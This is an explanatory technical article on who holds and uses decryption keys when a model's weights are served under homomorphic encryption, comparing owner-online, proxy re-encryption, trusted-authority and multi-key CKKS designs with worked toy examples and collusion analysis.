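# Who decrypts when a model is served with encrypted weights: owner, multi-key and threshold designs

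## What does encrypting the weights leave for someone to decrypt?

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key that decrypts them. The result is also encrypted, and whoever holds the secret key can decrypt it to get what the same calculation would have given on the original numbers. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and polynomials can approximate the other steps, so a computer can run the network on encrypted data. Most research on this protects the user, who encrypts a prompt so that the company running the model cannot read it.

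A company can use the same mathematics to protect a model it has trained. It encrypts the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and sends them to a hosting company, which runs the model without being able to read or copy it. The answer comes out encrypted under the key that protects the weights. The host must not have that key, so someone else has to help decrypt the answer before the user can read it. The owner can stay online and decrypt it, the owner and the user can hold separate keys that are both needed to decrypt it, or several parties can hold shares of a single key.

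### The owner, the host and the user

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes what each party involved in serving a model wants. The model owner, who trained the model or adapted someone else's, wants to keep the weights from both the host and the user. The user wants to keep prompts and outputs from the host and the owner. The host, which might be Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure, has no secret of its own here, but wants to be able to assure the owner and the user that it cannot access theirs.

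Pattern Labs and Anthropic meet these wishes with hardware. The weights and prompts are decrypted in a sealed area of the processor that even the host's operating system cannot read. They judged homomorphic encryption not yet mature enough for AI inference at scale. It has since improved but remains slow. In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) counted 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters under encryption, and estimated that encrypted inference is roughly four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. Its advantage is that the weights never exist in readable form on the host's machines, even inside a sealed area.

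Encrypting the weights protects their values and little else. The owner may also want to hide the model's architecture, but the host must know which operations to run. *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference on several GPUs, therefore treats the architecture as public in its threat model, along with the input size and the number of generated tokens. The threat model also excludes model stealing through the answers, since the user receives those anyway.

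Most existing systems keep the weights in plaintext. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), the host holds the plaintext weights of Llama 3, Meta's language model, and the user holds the only secret key. The host returns a ciphertext, which the user decrypts. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) describes this as the arrangement used in most earlier work, and mentions encrypted weights only as a possible extension. According to *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025), the choice between plaintext and encrypted weights depends on whether a third-party model owner agrees to share the model with the server. Where one company owns the model and runs the machines, plaintext weights do no harm.

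### What a ciphertext contains

Nearly all encrypted neural-network work uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate real numbers that Cheon, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, introduced. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair (c0, c1) that satisfies one equation:

c0 + c1·s = m + e (mod q)

Here s is the secret key, m is the message scaled up to a whole number, and e is a small random error, called the noise. All arithmetic wraps around at the modulus q, a very large integer, as hours do at twelve. To encrypt, a program draws c1 at random and sets c0 = −c1·s + m + e. To decrypt, the key holder computes c0 + c1·s, which cancels the random part and leaves m + e.

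As a toy example with single numbers, suppose q = 1,000,000, s = 3, and a weight of 0.25 is scaled by 1,000 to give m = 250. If c1 is 412,345 and e is 2, then c0 is 763,217. The key holder computes 763,217 + 3 × 412,345 = 2,000,252, drops the millions to get 252, and divides by 1,000 to get 0.252. Anyone who tries s = 2 instead gets a meaningless 587,907.

In the real scheme each of these numbers is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients. The coefficients of s are −1, 0 or 1 in the version that Ko (2025) teaches in *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. Chen, Dai and colleagues, in *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, used polynomials with 8,192 to 32,768 coefficients and moduli of 218 to 881 bits, for at least 128-bit security. The noise had a standard deviation of only 3.2. Without it, anybody could find s by solving the linear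 equations given by a ciphertext of a known message. The noise turns this into the "ring learning with errors" problem, which cryptographers assume is infeasible to solve.

The owner can also publish a public key, so that others can encrypt and only the holder of s can decrypt. The public key is a pair (b, a) with b = −a·s + e. The sender draws a small random v and two small errors e0 and e1, and computes c0 = v·b + m + e0 and c1 = v·a + e1. Put these into the equation and the terms in v·a·s cancel:

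c0 + c1·s = m + (v·e + e0 + e1·s)

The term in brackets is the noise, and it contains s. This is harmless as long as only the key holder sees that term. It becomes a problem when several key holders decrypt together and show each other partial results, so they have to mask those results with fresh noise.

A polynomial with n coefficients encodes n/2 separate values, each in a position called a slot. With 16,384 coefficients there are 8,192 slots, so Chen and colleagues could fit a whole 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit into one 1.75 MB ciphertext. Adding or multiplying two ciphertexts acts on every slot in parallel. Encoding loses a little precision. In Ko's small example, with a scale of 1,024, 1.1 + 4.3i comes back as 1.0997 + 4.3007i.

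### Calculating without the key

To add two ciphertexts, the host adds their parts. To multiply one by a number it knows, it multiplies both parts by that number. Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder, because it brings in the square of the key:

(c0 + c1·s)(c0′ + c1′·s) = d0 + d1·s + d2·s²

The host can compute d0, d1 and d2 from the ciphertexts alone, but the result has three parts, and the next multiplications would bring in s⁴ and s⁸. An evaluation key prevents this. It is essentially an encryption of s² under s, which the owner of s makes once and gives to the host. The host uses it to turn the d2·s² term into an ordinary pair under s. This is a case of key switching, which changes the key that decrypts a message without changing the message.

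Ko shows that simply multiplying d2 by the evaluation key fails, because it also multiplies the key's noise by d2, which can be as large as the modulus, and the noise then overwhelms the message. Working schemes either split d2 into small digits first, or do the step at a much larger modulus and divide back down. Moving values between slots needs further evaluation keys, since each rotation leaves the ciphertext under a scrambled version of the key and the host has to switch it back to s. All these evaluation keys encrypt the secret key in some form, some of them under that same key, so their safety rests on an extra assumption, "circular security", that a scheme stays secure when it encrypts its own key. Under that assumption, an evaluation key lets the host compute but not decrypt.

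Noise limits how far a calculation can go. In their survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys*, Aloufi, Hu and colleagues (2020) give the rule of thumb that an addition doubles the noise and a multiplication squares it. Multiplication also squares the scale, so a scale of 1,000 becomes 1,000,000. In CKKS the host handles both by dividing the ciphertext by the scale after each multiplication, which rounds off the lowest digits and shrinks the modulus by the same factor. Each successive multiplication therefore uses up one "level" of the modulus. The digit classifier of Chen and colleagues, which has one convolution and two fully connected layers, with a squaring after each of the first two layers, needed six levels.

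A deep network uses up the multiplications a ciphertext can take, and the host then has to bootstrap, that is, refresh the ciphertext so that it can take more. In CKKS, the host starts by treating the exhausted ciphertext, whose modulus has shrunk to some small q0, as if it had the largest modulus again. The ciphertext then encrypts the old value μ plus an unknown whole multiple of q0. The host removes this multiple by evaluating, on the encrypted data, a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division by q0. The message stays encrypted under s throughout.

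### Why the host cannot deliver an answer alone

Suppose the user sends the number 4 unencrypted, to be multiplied by the toy weight. The host multiplies both parts of the ciphertext by 4 and gets (52,868, 649,380), a correct encryption of the answer. Anyone who knows that s = 3 can decrypt it: 52,868 + 3 × 649,380 = 2,001,008, which leaves 1,008, or about 1, as it should. The host does not know s and cannot remove it by computing, because adding, multiplying, rotating and bootstrapping all take ciphertexts under s and produce ciphertexts under s.

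The owner also could not give the host a tool for decrypting answers. Encrypted answers and encrypted weights have the same form and use the same key, s, so a tool that decrypts any ciphertext under s would also decrypt the weights.

Encrypting the prompt too does not let the host decrypt the answer. If the user encrypts the prompt under the owner's public key, decrypting the answer still takes the owner's secret key s, and the owner can read the prompt if the host passes it on. If the user encrypts it under a separate key t, the product of weight and prompt contains terms in s, t and s·t, so decrypting it takes both secrets.

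Key switching could let the owner go offline while users decrypt their own answers, but it could also expose the weights. The owner would give the host a key that converts ciphertexts under s into ciphertexts under the user's key. Aloufi and colleagues, who discuss this as proxy re-encryption, point out that in lattice schemes the conversion key is an encryption of s under the user's key. If the host gives the conversion key to the user, the user can decrypt it to get s, which exposes all the weights.

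### Semi-honest, malicious, colluding

That is an example of collusion, in which two or more parties pool their keys and what they have seen. Neither the host nor the user could have recovered the weights alone.

A semi-honest host follows the protocol, running the right network on the right prompt and returning the right ciphertext, but it keeps copies of every ciphertext and evaluation key and searches them for information. Aloufi and colleagues note that nobody can detect this, because nothing abnormal happens, so the protocol has to prevent the host from extracting information. Most encrypted-inference systems assume a semi-honest host.

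*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes how a malicious host could send some of the encrypted weights out for decryption in place of the answer. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because it keeps the data confidential but does not guarantee that the host has done the calculation it was asked to do.

A design can be secure against a semi-honest host but not a malicious one. Chen and colleagues correctly argue that in their two-key design a semi-honest host learns nothing about one party's input, even if it colludes with the other party. Sperling and Kulkarni accept this, but their attack defeats the same design when the host is malicious.

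The arrangements for decryption differ on three points, and the same questions apply to each:

1. Who holds key material? This covers full secret keys, shares of a key, and conversion keys like the one above, which look like harmless public data until the wrong person gets them.
2. Who must be online for each answer? An owner who has to act on every reply is running a service again, which is part of what it hired the host to do.
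3. Which parties together could recover the weights, or the prompts? For the weights the pair to worry about is usually the host and a user, and anyone who can open an account can be a user. For the prompts it is the host and the owner, who already have a contract with each other.

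## Can the model owner stay online and decrypt every output?

The simplest arrangement needs one key pair, which the owner makes. The owner keeps the secret key s, publishes the public key, encrypts the weights and sends them to the host along with the evaluation keys. After this one-time setup, each request takes four steps:

1. The user encrypts the prompt under the owner's public key and sends it to the host.
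2. The host runs the model on the encrypted weights and prompt, which gives an encrypted answer.
3. The host sends the encrypted answer to the owner.
4. The owner decrypts it with s and sends the answer to the user over an ordinary secure connection.

The weights and the prompt are encrypted under the same key, so the host can use ordinary CKKS. A user who does not mind the host reading the prompt could send it unencrypted, which would save some work. But *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, a post by the homomorphic-encryption software company Zama, points out that the first layer's results would still be encrypted, so the later layers would still have to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts.

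The owner has to decrypt every output, but this takes far less computation than running the model. *Secure Outsourced Matrix Computation and Application to Neural Networks*, by Jiang, Kim and colleagues, presented E2DM ("encrypted data and encrypted model"), the first homomorphic-encryption system to run an encrypted neural network on encrypted inputs. The host took 28.59 seconds to classify 64 images of handwritten digits, and the key holder took 0.07 seconds to decrypt all 64 results, about 400 times less. The ciphertext sent for decryption was only 0.063 MB, compared with 0.355 MB for a fresh one, because the calculation had reduced the modulus from about 182 bits to 32. The network was tiny and the security level was 80 bits, low by today's standards, but the difference in workload explains why an owner might hire a host and still be willing to decrypt.

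### What the owner sees

The owner reads every answer. It does not receive the prompts, but it can decrypt any that the host passes on. The host may have kept prompts for years, so if the two cooperate, they can read every stored prompt, including those sent long before they agreed to do so.

Even without the host's help, the owner learns much about the prompts, because a summary or translation reveals most of the text it came from. Sperling and Kulkarni note that a model's output on private data is itself private, and that in some applications the input can be reconstructed from the output.

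The weights are better protected. Even if the host and a user pool everything they have, they still lack s, so they cannot decrypt any of the weights by themselves. They also cannot read another user's prompt.

### Decrypting without seeing the answer

The owner can help to decrypt an answer without reading it. In the ciphertext equation, c0 + c1·s = m + e, only the term c1·s involves the secret key. The host can therefore split the encrypted answer, sending c1 to the owner and c0 to the user. The owner multiplies c1 by s, adds some fresh noise f, and sends the result to the user:

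p = c1·s + f

The user adds c0 to p and gets c0 + c1·s + f = m + e + f, which is the answer with a little extra noise. The value p is a decryption share. Chen and colleagues use shares of the same form in their two-key design, where each key holder multiplies its own part of the ciphertext by its own key.

In the toy example, the encrypted answer to "0.25 times 4" was (52,868, 649,380), and the owner's key was 3. The owner receives 649,380, multiplies it by 3, and drops the millions to get 948,140. The owner then adds noise of 7 and sends 948,147 to the user. The user adds 52,868, drops the million to get 1,015, and divides by the scale to get 1.015, compared with the correct answer of 1.

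The noise f protects the owner's key s. Without it, a user who got c1 from the host would know both c1 and c1·s, and could solve for s. The owner also has to send p over a connection that the host cannot read, because the host has c0 and could use p to finish the decryption itself.

Keeping the owner from learning anything from c1 alone takes one more step. The owner made the encrypted weights, so it knows that the weight's c1 was 412,345. When it receives 649,380, it can work out that this is 4 times 412,345, less a million, so the user's number was 4. To prevent this, before sending c1, the host adds a fresh encryption of zero, made with the owner's public key. This leaves the message unchanged apart from a little noise, but makes c1 look random even to someone who holds s.

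That step also stops the owner from checking what it is helping to decrypt. Once the host has randomised the c1 of an answer, it looks exactly like the c1 of a weight, so a malicious host could get the owner to help decrypt the weights. An owner who sees the whole answer can notice that it is a list of parameters, but then it also reads the user's data. Checking answers without reading them would require a further protocol.

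Blind decryption also protects the user from the owner only if the host and the owner don't collude. The prompts are still encrypted under the owner's key, and the host can still pass them to the owner, along with the missing c0 of every answer.

### Leaving a conversion key with the host

The owner could avoid this traffic with proxy re-encryption, by giving the host a conversion key for each user. Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss introduced the idea in 1998, and one of its uses is forwarding encrypted email. In *Fast Proxy Re-Encryption for Publish/Subscribe Systems*, Polyakov, Rohloff and colleagues (2017) built it from the key switching that homomorphic encryption already uses. They wanted publishers to be able to encrypt data before knowing who would read it, much as a model owner encrypts weights before knowing who will use the model.

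Suppose the user has a secret key t and has published the matching public key. The host holds an answer (c0, c1) encrypted under s. To convert it to an encryption under t, the host needs c1·s encrypted under t. The owner can make this possible by encrypting both s and 1,000·s under the user's public key in advance. These two ciphertexts make up the conversion key.

In the toy example, c1 is 649,380, or 649 × 1,000 + 380. The host multiplies the encryption of 1,000·s by 649 and the encryption of s by 380, then adds the results to get an encryption of c1·s under the user's key, t. Adding c0 gives an encryption of c0 + c1·s = m + e under the same key. The host does not see s or m, and the owner can be offline. Real schemes limit the noise with smaller digits or a larger modulus, as they do with evaluation keys.

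The conversion is fast. In *HRA-Secure Homomorphic Lattice-Based Proxy Re-Encryption with Tight Security*, Cohen, Cousins and colleagues measured about 2 milliseconds per ciphertext on an ordinary desktop computer, using the open-source library OpenFHE. Their test used BGV, a scheme for whole numbers, and they say the same method works for CKKS.

The toy numbers show how easily a user who gets hold of the conversion key can extract s from it. Say the user's key is t = 5 and the owner's encryption of 1,000·s is the pair (643,858, 271,828). The user computes

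643,858 + 5 × 271,828 = 2,002,998

and drops the millions to get 2,998. That is 3,000 with a little noise, so s is 3. In the real scheme s has thousands of coefficients, each of them −1, 0 or 1, and the user rounds each one in the same way. Besides the weights, s also unlocks every other user's prompt.

The host can open an account itself, so it doesn't need a dishonest user. It can choose the secret key t, publish the matching public key, and wait for the owner to make a conversion key for that account. The design therefore protects the weights only if the host never obtains any user's secret key, including one it made itself.

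Researchers who work on proxy re-encryption know that the conversion key can put the owner's secret key at risk. In an OpenFHE forum thread about *Fast Proxy Re-Encryption for Publish/Subscribe Systems*, jmall asked whether a subscriber could use the conversion key to get the owner's secret key. The reply was that the design assumed nobody would share the conversion key with the subscriber. That may be reasonable for a publisher running its own servers, but here the owner encrypted the weights to protect them from the party that holds the conversion key.

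A user can also recover s without seeing the conversion key. The converted answer still carries noise from the original ciphertext. According to Cohen and colleagues, a user who sees the ciphertext both before and after conversion can work out that noise and then solve linear equations for s. They fix this by adding an encryption of zero and a large amount of noise before converting. This makes it safe for the user to see both ciphertexts, but not the conversion key. Their security definition does not cover an attacker who holds a conversion key from an honest owner to a user the attacker controls. A host with its own account would hold such a key.

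### Conversion keys that resist collusion

Some schemes protect s even when the host and a user collude. *A Lattice-Based Homomorphic Proxy Re-Encryption Scheme with Strong Anti-Collusion for Cloud Computing* (2021) makes the conversion key from a trapdoor, which is secret information about a lattice that lets its holder solve certain equations with small numbers. The conversion key is one such solution, and it does not reveal the trapdoor. The scheme assumes that a trusted authority sets up the public parameters and that the proxy follows the protocol. It also encrypts one bit at a time, so it is poorly suited to neural networks.

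Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Collusion-Safe Proxy Re-Encryption*, give a general method for making an ordinary scheme safe against collusion by doubling the size of its keys. They also found that many schemes did not keep the owner's key secret, including a published one whose designers had claimed that it did.

Keeping the owner's secret key s hidden does not protect the weights if the host and a user collude. The host can use the conversion key to convert the encrypted weights to the user's key, and the user can then decrypt them, without either learning s. The collusion guarantee can only cover ciphertexts that the conversion key does not work on. The owner cannot make the weights unconvertible, because the host computes the answers from them. If the host can convert whatever it computes, it can multiply a weight by 1 and convert the result.

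A conversion key that worked only for a chosen function would be more useful. Zhou, Liu and colleagues built such keys in *Fine-Grained Proxy Re-Encryption*. In their example, a patient lets a doctor see two of three test results, and the conversion deletes the third. A model owner would want a key that turns the encrypted weights and a prompt into the model's answer and does nothing else. But the scheme supports only deletions and linear functions with small coefficients, which do not include neural networks. Cohen and colleagues add that it has no implementation and no practical parameters.

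Splitting the conversion key does help. Nakashima, Sugizaki and colleagues, in *Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Threshold Re-Encryption*, divide it among N proxies, which could be servers at different companies. The user first picks a random masking key r, and the owner adds it to its own key to get s + r. The owner then splits s + r into N random-looking numbers that add up to it, and gives one to each proxy. Each proxy multiplies c1 by its number, and adding up the results and c0 gives

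c0 + c1·(s + r) = m + e + c1·r

The user knows r, so it can remove the last term and read the answer. If all N proxies collude without the user, they get only s + r and learn nothing about s. If the user colludes with all but one proxy, they lack that proxy's number, so they can neither recover the key nor convert the weights on their own. Only all N proxies and the user together can recover s.

Nakashima and colleagues assume that every proxy follows the protocol and that secure connections link all the parties. A proxy that converts whatever it receives would also convert weights for a malicious host. The proxies have to be independent of each other and of the host. The owner can go offline once it has dealt with a new user, but all N proxies must be online for each answer. Nakashima and colleagues intended their method for calculations on data from many people who each hold a key, and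 they expect it to be better than having all those people decrypt together when they far outnumber the proxies. A model has only one owner, so the only benefit is that the owner can go offline.

### Giving the key to a trusted third party

E2DM solves the same problem by adding a third party, an authority that holds the secret key. The model owner and the users encrypt under the authority's public key. In the test with 64 images, the model owner first sent the host 166 MB of encrypted weights, and the user then sent it 17.4 MB of encrypted images. The host sent the single result ciphertext to the authority, which decrypted it, picked the highest of the ten scores for each image, and passed the results to the user. The model owner can go offline once it has uploaded the weights.

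When an authority holds the key s instead of the owner, the owner cannot read the users' prompts even with the host's help, which is a real improvement for users. A host that opens an account also gets no key material. But the authority and the host together can read both the prompts and the weights. When the owner held the key, only the owner could help the host get the weights. Now the owner has to trust the authority with the whole model.

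Jiang and colleagues argue only that a semi-honest host learns nothing from the ciphertexts. In their threat model, they don't specify who the authority is or what happens if it cooperates with the host. The authority could also decrypt blindly, receiving only c1 as the owner did above, and then it would not see the answers unless the host also sent it c0. The sealed processor areas that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe could act as the authority, holding only the key instead of the model. The key is much smaller than the model, so there would be less to protect, but the secrecy of the weights would again depend on the hardware.

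Chen and colleagues see E2DM's need for an authority as its weakness, and they avoid it by using two separate keys. Their system classified one image in 1.8 seconds, while E2DM classified a batch of 64 in 28.59 seconds, or 0.45 seconds per image. These figures don't show that the single key made E2DM slow, and the two systems also differ in their security levels and in how they pack the images.

### What the owner gains by being online

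An owner who takes part in every decryption can count the answers each user gets, refuse suspicious requests, and cut a user off. These controls matter because users can learn about a model from its answers even when its weights are encrypted. Zama raises this objection to encrypted weights in general, arguing that they are not enough to keep a model private if users can decrypt as many answers as they like. It advises leaving the weights unencrypted and running the model on servers that the model's owner trusts.

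The host could do the counting instead, but then the limit would depend on the party that the owner does not trust. With a conversion key, the owner could not enforce a limit, because the host could keep using the key after the owner asks for its deletion. An online owner can stop decrypting outputs for a user or for the host. When a hosting contract ends, the host may still have a copy of the encrypted weights, but it can no longer get readable answers from them.

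A blind owner counts answers less precisely because it counts ciphertexts, each of which can hold many answers. One E2DM ciphertext held the scores for 64 images and had room for 4,096 numbers. To limit the number of answers, the owner therefore also has to limit how much a ciphertext can carry, without being able to see what is inside.

An owner who sees the answers can reduce them before sending them to the user, as E2DM's authority did by picking the highest score. This step is easy after decryption but awkward for the host, which can only add and multiply encrypted numbers. Giving the user one label instead of ten exact scores also reveals less about the model. In the blind design, the user gets all the scores unless the host picks the highest one under encryption.

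### What it costs

If the owner's server goes down, nobody gets an answer, however many machines the host has running. Each answer also has to go through the owner before it reaches the user. Decryption takes little time, as E2DM's 0.07 seconds for 64 images shows, so most of the added delay comes from the network. A classifier needs one extra trip per request, but a language model would need one for each piece of text it generates.

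The owner also has to keep the secret key s on a machine that is always online to answer the host's requests. Anyone who breaks into that machine and gets a copy of the encrypted weights can decrypt the model. If the owner could go offline after encrypting the weights, it could store s offline too.

Using the key so often is a risk even if nobody breaks in. Each decryption share reveals a tiny amount about s, and the noise f has to hide the total. For conversion, Cohen and colleagues use an analysis from work on CKKS decryption, in which the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of ciphertexts an attacker can request. They say applications usually allow between about a thousand and a million. Going from a thousand to a million takes 32 times as much noise, or five more bits. A busy service could give a million answers in a day, so the owner has to set a limit in advance and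 change the key when the service reaches it.

To change the key, the owner can encrypt the weights under a new key and upload them again, or give the host a conversion key from the old key to the new one. This conversion key is much safer than one made for a user, because the owner holds both secret keys. But the host may have kept a copy of the weights encrypted under the old key, and an attacker who later gets that key can still decrypt the copy. The owner therefore has to protect every key it has ever used for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

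## How can the owner and the user each keep their own key?

An owner who holds the only secret key can read any prompt that the host passes on. Users would be safer with their own keys, but then the host has to multiply a weight encrypted under one key by a prompt encrypted under another. Multi-key encryption makes this possible. The owner and the user each generate a key pair independently, and decrypting the host's result requires both secret keys.

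### Multiplying across unrelated keys

*On-the-Fly Multiparty Computation on the Cloud via Multikey Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (López-Alt, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan, 2014, the full version of a 2012 paper) introduced multi-key encryption for people who upload encrypted data to a cloud server and then go offline. The server can choose later which function to compute and on whose data. The people whose data it used come back only at the end, to approve that choice and decrypt the result together. Their work depends on the size of their data, the size of the result and the number of participants, but not on the size of the calculation. This suits a model owner, who could upload encrypted weights once and come back only to help decrypt answers.

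They built their scheme on NTRU, a lattice encryption method from the 1990s. An NTRU ciphertext is a single polynomial c, and the secret key is a small polynomial f. To decrypt a bit, the key holder computes f·c modulo q and checks whether the result is even or odd. The server can multiply two ciphertexts under different keys directly, because

(f1·c1)(f2·c2) = (f1·f2)(c1·c2)

so the product decrypts under f1·f2. With single numbers, take q = 10,007, f1 = 3 and f2 = 5. The ciphertexts 6,675 and 8,009 both encrypt 1, because 3 × 6,675 leaves 11 after dropping multiples of q, 5 × 8,009 leaves 17, and both are odd. The product of the ciphertexts is 2,681 modulo q. Multiplying that by both keys leaves 187, which is 11 × 17 and also odd, so the product encrypts 1 × 1 = 1.

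If the server multiplies this result by another ciphertext under f1, the product is encrypted under f1²·f2. The key holders would then have to know how many times each input was used in the calculation. López-Alt and colleagues avoided this with a key-switching step after each multiplication, which brings every key back to the first power.

The NTRU scheme rests on a less standard assumption than learning with errors (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*). Later schemes used learning with errors, but the early ones among them encrypted a single bit in a ciphertext that grew with the square of the number of keys. *Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption from TFHE*, by Chen, Chillotti and Song, presented the first implementation of any multi-key scheme, which computed one logic gate at a time. The 2019 design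 by Chen, Dai and colleagues was the first practical one to pack thousands of numbers into each ciphertext, which neural networks need. It has versions for CKKS and for BFV, a scheme for whole numbers.

### Following a weight and a prompt

Call the owner's secret key s_o and the user's s_u. In the design of Chen and colleagues, a ciphertext that involves both keys has three parts, and it decrypts by the equation

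c0 + c_o·s_o + c_u·s_u = m + e (mod q)

The owner encrypts a weight in ordinary CKKS, which gives a pair (c0, c_o). The host writes this pair as (c0, c_o, 0) and the user's encrypted number as (c0′, 0, c_u). The added zeros don't affect decryption, because zero times a key is zero. Both ciphertexts now have the same form, so the host can add them position by position.

Multiplying them gives four terms:

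(c0 + c_o·s_o)(c0′ + c_u·s_u) = c0·c0′ + c0′·c_o·s_o + c0·c_u·s_u + c_o·c_u·s_o·s_u

The first three terms fit the three positions. The last, the cross term, contains the product of the two secret keys. With a single secret key, the evaluation key removes the s² term. Here nobody knows both s_o and s_u, so nobody can directly make an evaluation key for their product.

### Removing the cross term

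Chen and colleagues found that the host can assemble what it needs from keys that the owner and the user publish separately. Both start from the same public random value, a. The user's ordinary public key already contains

b_u = −a·s_u + noise

The owner draws another small secret, r, and publishes two things as its evaluation key:

- d = r·a + s_o + noise, which hides s_o behind r
- a pair (k0, k1) that encrypts r under s_o, so that k0 + k1·s_o = r + noise

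Write x for c_o·c_u, which the host can compute. The host needs a three-part ciphertext that decrypts to x·s_o·s_u, and makes it in two steps:

1. It multiplies d by x and puts the result in the user's position. Decryption will multiply this by s_u, which gives x·s_o·s_u, as wanted, plus an unwanted r·x·a·s_u. Since a·s_u is −b_u apart from noise, the unwanted part equals −r·x·b_u.
2. It computes B = x·b_u from the user's public key, then multiplies both k0 and k1 by B. This gives an encryption of r·B under the owner's key, which cancels the unwanted part.

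The numbers are easy to check if we leave out the noise. Let q = 10,007, s_o = 3, s_u = 5, a = 1,000 and r = 2. The user publishes b_u = −5,000, which is 5,007 modulo q. The owner publishes d = 2,003 and the pair (7,909, 700), which encrypts 2 because 7,909 + 3 × 700 = 10,009. Suppose x is 4, so the host wants an encryption of 4 × 3 × 5 = 60. It puts 4 × 2,003 = 8,012 in the user's position. Then B = 4 × 5,007, which leaves 14, and 14 times the pair leaves (649, 9,800). The host's ciphertext is (649, 9,800, 8,012), and it decrypts correctly:

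649 + 9,800 × 3 + 8,012 × 5 = 70,109, which leaves 60

The host never needed s_o, s_u or r. The real scheme limits noise in the same ways as single-key evaluation. The host splits x into small digits, so a, b_u, d and the pair each become a list with one entry per digit.

Later multiplications also produce s_o² and s_u², and the owner and the user can each publish an ordinary evaluation key for their own square. Rotating the slots is simpler because each part of the ciphertext involves only one party's key, and the host switches that part back with the same party's rotation key. The scheme relies on circular security, as ordinary evaluation keys do, because s_o is encrypted under r and r under s_o.

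### The random value that everybody shares

The two unwanted terms cancel only because the owner's d and the user's b_u contain the same a. If the user had generated b_u from a different a, it would have no relation to a·s_u and the host's result would be meaningless. Every party therefore has to generate its keys from the same public random list, called a common reference string or common random string.

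The list can be public, but nobody should be able to choose it, because whoever did could build in a trapdoor and use it to work out the secret key behind any public key made from the list. This is a problem if the model owner publishes a along with its own keys, which is the obvious arrangement, since users want to keep the owner from reading their prompts. A common remedy is to compute the list by applying a public hash function to a fixed phrase, so that any user can check how it was made.

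Min, Park and Song (2026) removed the need for a shared list in *Multi-key Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Interactive Setup in the Plain Model*. Their multi-key scheme is the first based on ring learning with errors that requires neither a trusted setup nor any contact between the parties before they generate their keys. They implemented it and showed how to use it to convert CKKS and BFV to the multi-key setting.

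### Decrypting with two keys

Suppose the host finishes its calculation with the ciphertext (5,416, 1,234, 4,321). The keys and q are the same as before, and the scale is 100. Decryption then works as follows:

1. The host sends 1,234 to the owner, and 5,416 and 4,321 to the user.
2. The owner multiplies 1,234 by its key, 3, and sends the result, 3,702, to the user. This is the owner's decryption share.
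3. The user multiplies 4,321 by its key, 5, and gets 21,605, which leaves 1,591. This is the user's share.
4. The user adds 5,416 + 3,702 + 1,591 = 10,709, which leaves 702, and divides by 100 to get 7.02.

The answer is about 7, and the remaining 0.02 is noise. In practice the owner also adds fresh noise to its share, as in single-key blind decryption.

Chen and colleagues let anyone with c0 and all the shares combine them. When a host serves a model, the user should do this, because whichever party receives the other's share can read the answer. The user then never has to send anyone a number computed from s_u. Even if the host gives the owner the whole ciphertext, the owner can only add 5,416 and 3,702 to get 9,118, from which it can learn nothing about the answer without the user's 1,591.

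The owner also cannot read the prompts, even with the host's help, because they are encrypted under s_u. The host can therefore skip the encryption of zero that blind decryption needs under a single key. The weights are also safe from a host and a user who only pool what they have, since neither has s_o. They are not safe from a malicious host that gets the owner to help decrypt the weights themselves.

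The owner should still send its share over a connection the host cannot read. Wu and colleagues showed why, using calculations that consist only of additions. If the host adds an encrypted prompt to an encrypted weight, the sum has the weight's c_o in the owner's position, so the owner's share is c_o·s_o plus a little noise. The host still has the weight's c0 and can add it to the share to get the weight.

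Their example was federated learning, in which many clients train a model together and the server should see only the sum of their encrypted updates. Anyone who saw a client's share could recover that client's update. Wu and colleagues fixed this by adding an encrypted random mask to each ciphertext, which disappears only when all the parties' shares are combined. In their tests, this less than doubled the running time and the traffic. Multiplying a weight by an encrypted prompt scrambles the owner's part of the ciphertext, so the simple recovery fails for a neural network's output. A careful owner would not rely on that alone, because the host decides which ciphertexts to send.

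Cao, Chatel and Knabenhans also note, in *HE-Based On-the-Fly MPC, Revisited*, that the security proof for the protocol of López-Alt and colleagues does not cover approximate schemes, such as CKKS, or circuit privacy. Circuit privacy means that a decrypted result reveals nothing about the calculation beyond the result itself. The proof therefore gives an owner who uses CKKS no guarantee about what the answers reveal about its weights.

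### Serving a new user with the same weights

The owner encrypts the weights under its own key and does not have to know who will use them. When a new user signs up, the host stores that user's keys and adds a zero to the encrypted weights in the user's position. The owner does not re-encrypt or upload anything, and its first contact with the new user may be a request to help decrypt an answer. The host can serve a thousand users from one encrypted copy of the model.

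Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2025) describe this as the main advantage over schemes in which the parties share one joint key. The overhead of joint-key schemes doesn't grow with the number of parties, but their ciphertexts are harder to reuse and it is harder for new people to join.

Each user has to upload keys once, and their size depends on the encryption settings rather than on the number of weights. At the settings Chen and colleagues used for their digit classifier, a public key takes 7 MB and an evaluation key 21 MB, and generating both takes less than a tenth of a second. Each party must also supply another key, of about 14 MB by the same arithmetic, for every distance by which the model rotates its slots. Their largest settings, which allow deeper calculations, raise the public key to 60 MB and the evaluation key to 180 MB. In the 2019 experiment, one user's keys took up more space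 than the whole encrypted model, but a large language model would be far larger than the keys.

Serving more users also doesn't make an answer slower, because a calculation on one user's prompt involves only the owner's key and that user's key, however many other users have keys on the host's machines. A third key would be involved only if a single answer used two users' encrypted data.

### Why the owner still has to act on every answer

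Any result computed from the encrypted weights contains a part that only the owner's key, s_o, can cancel, so the owner has to make a decryption share for each answer. This takes little work. In the digit classifier, the owner would receive about 0.12 MB and send back a share of the same size. But the owner still needs a machine that is always online and holds s_o, just as it does when it holds the only key.

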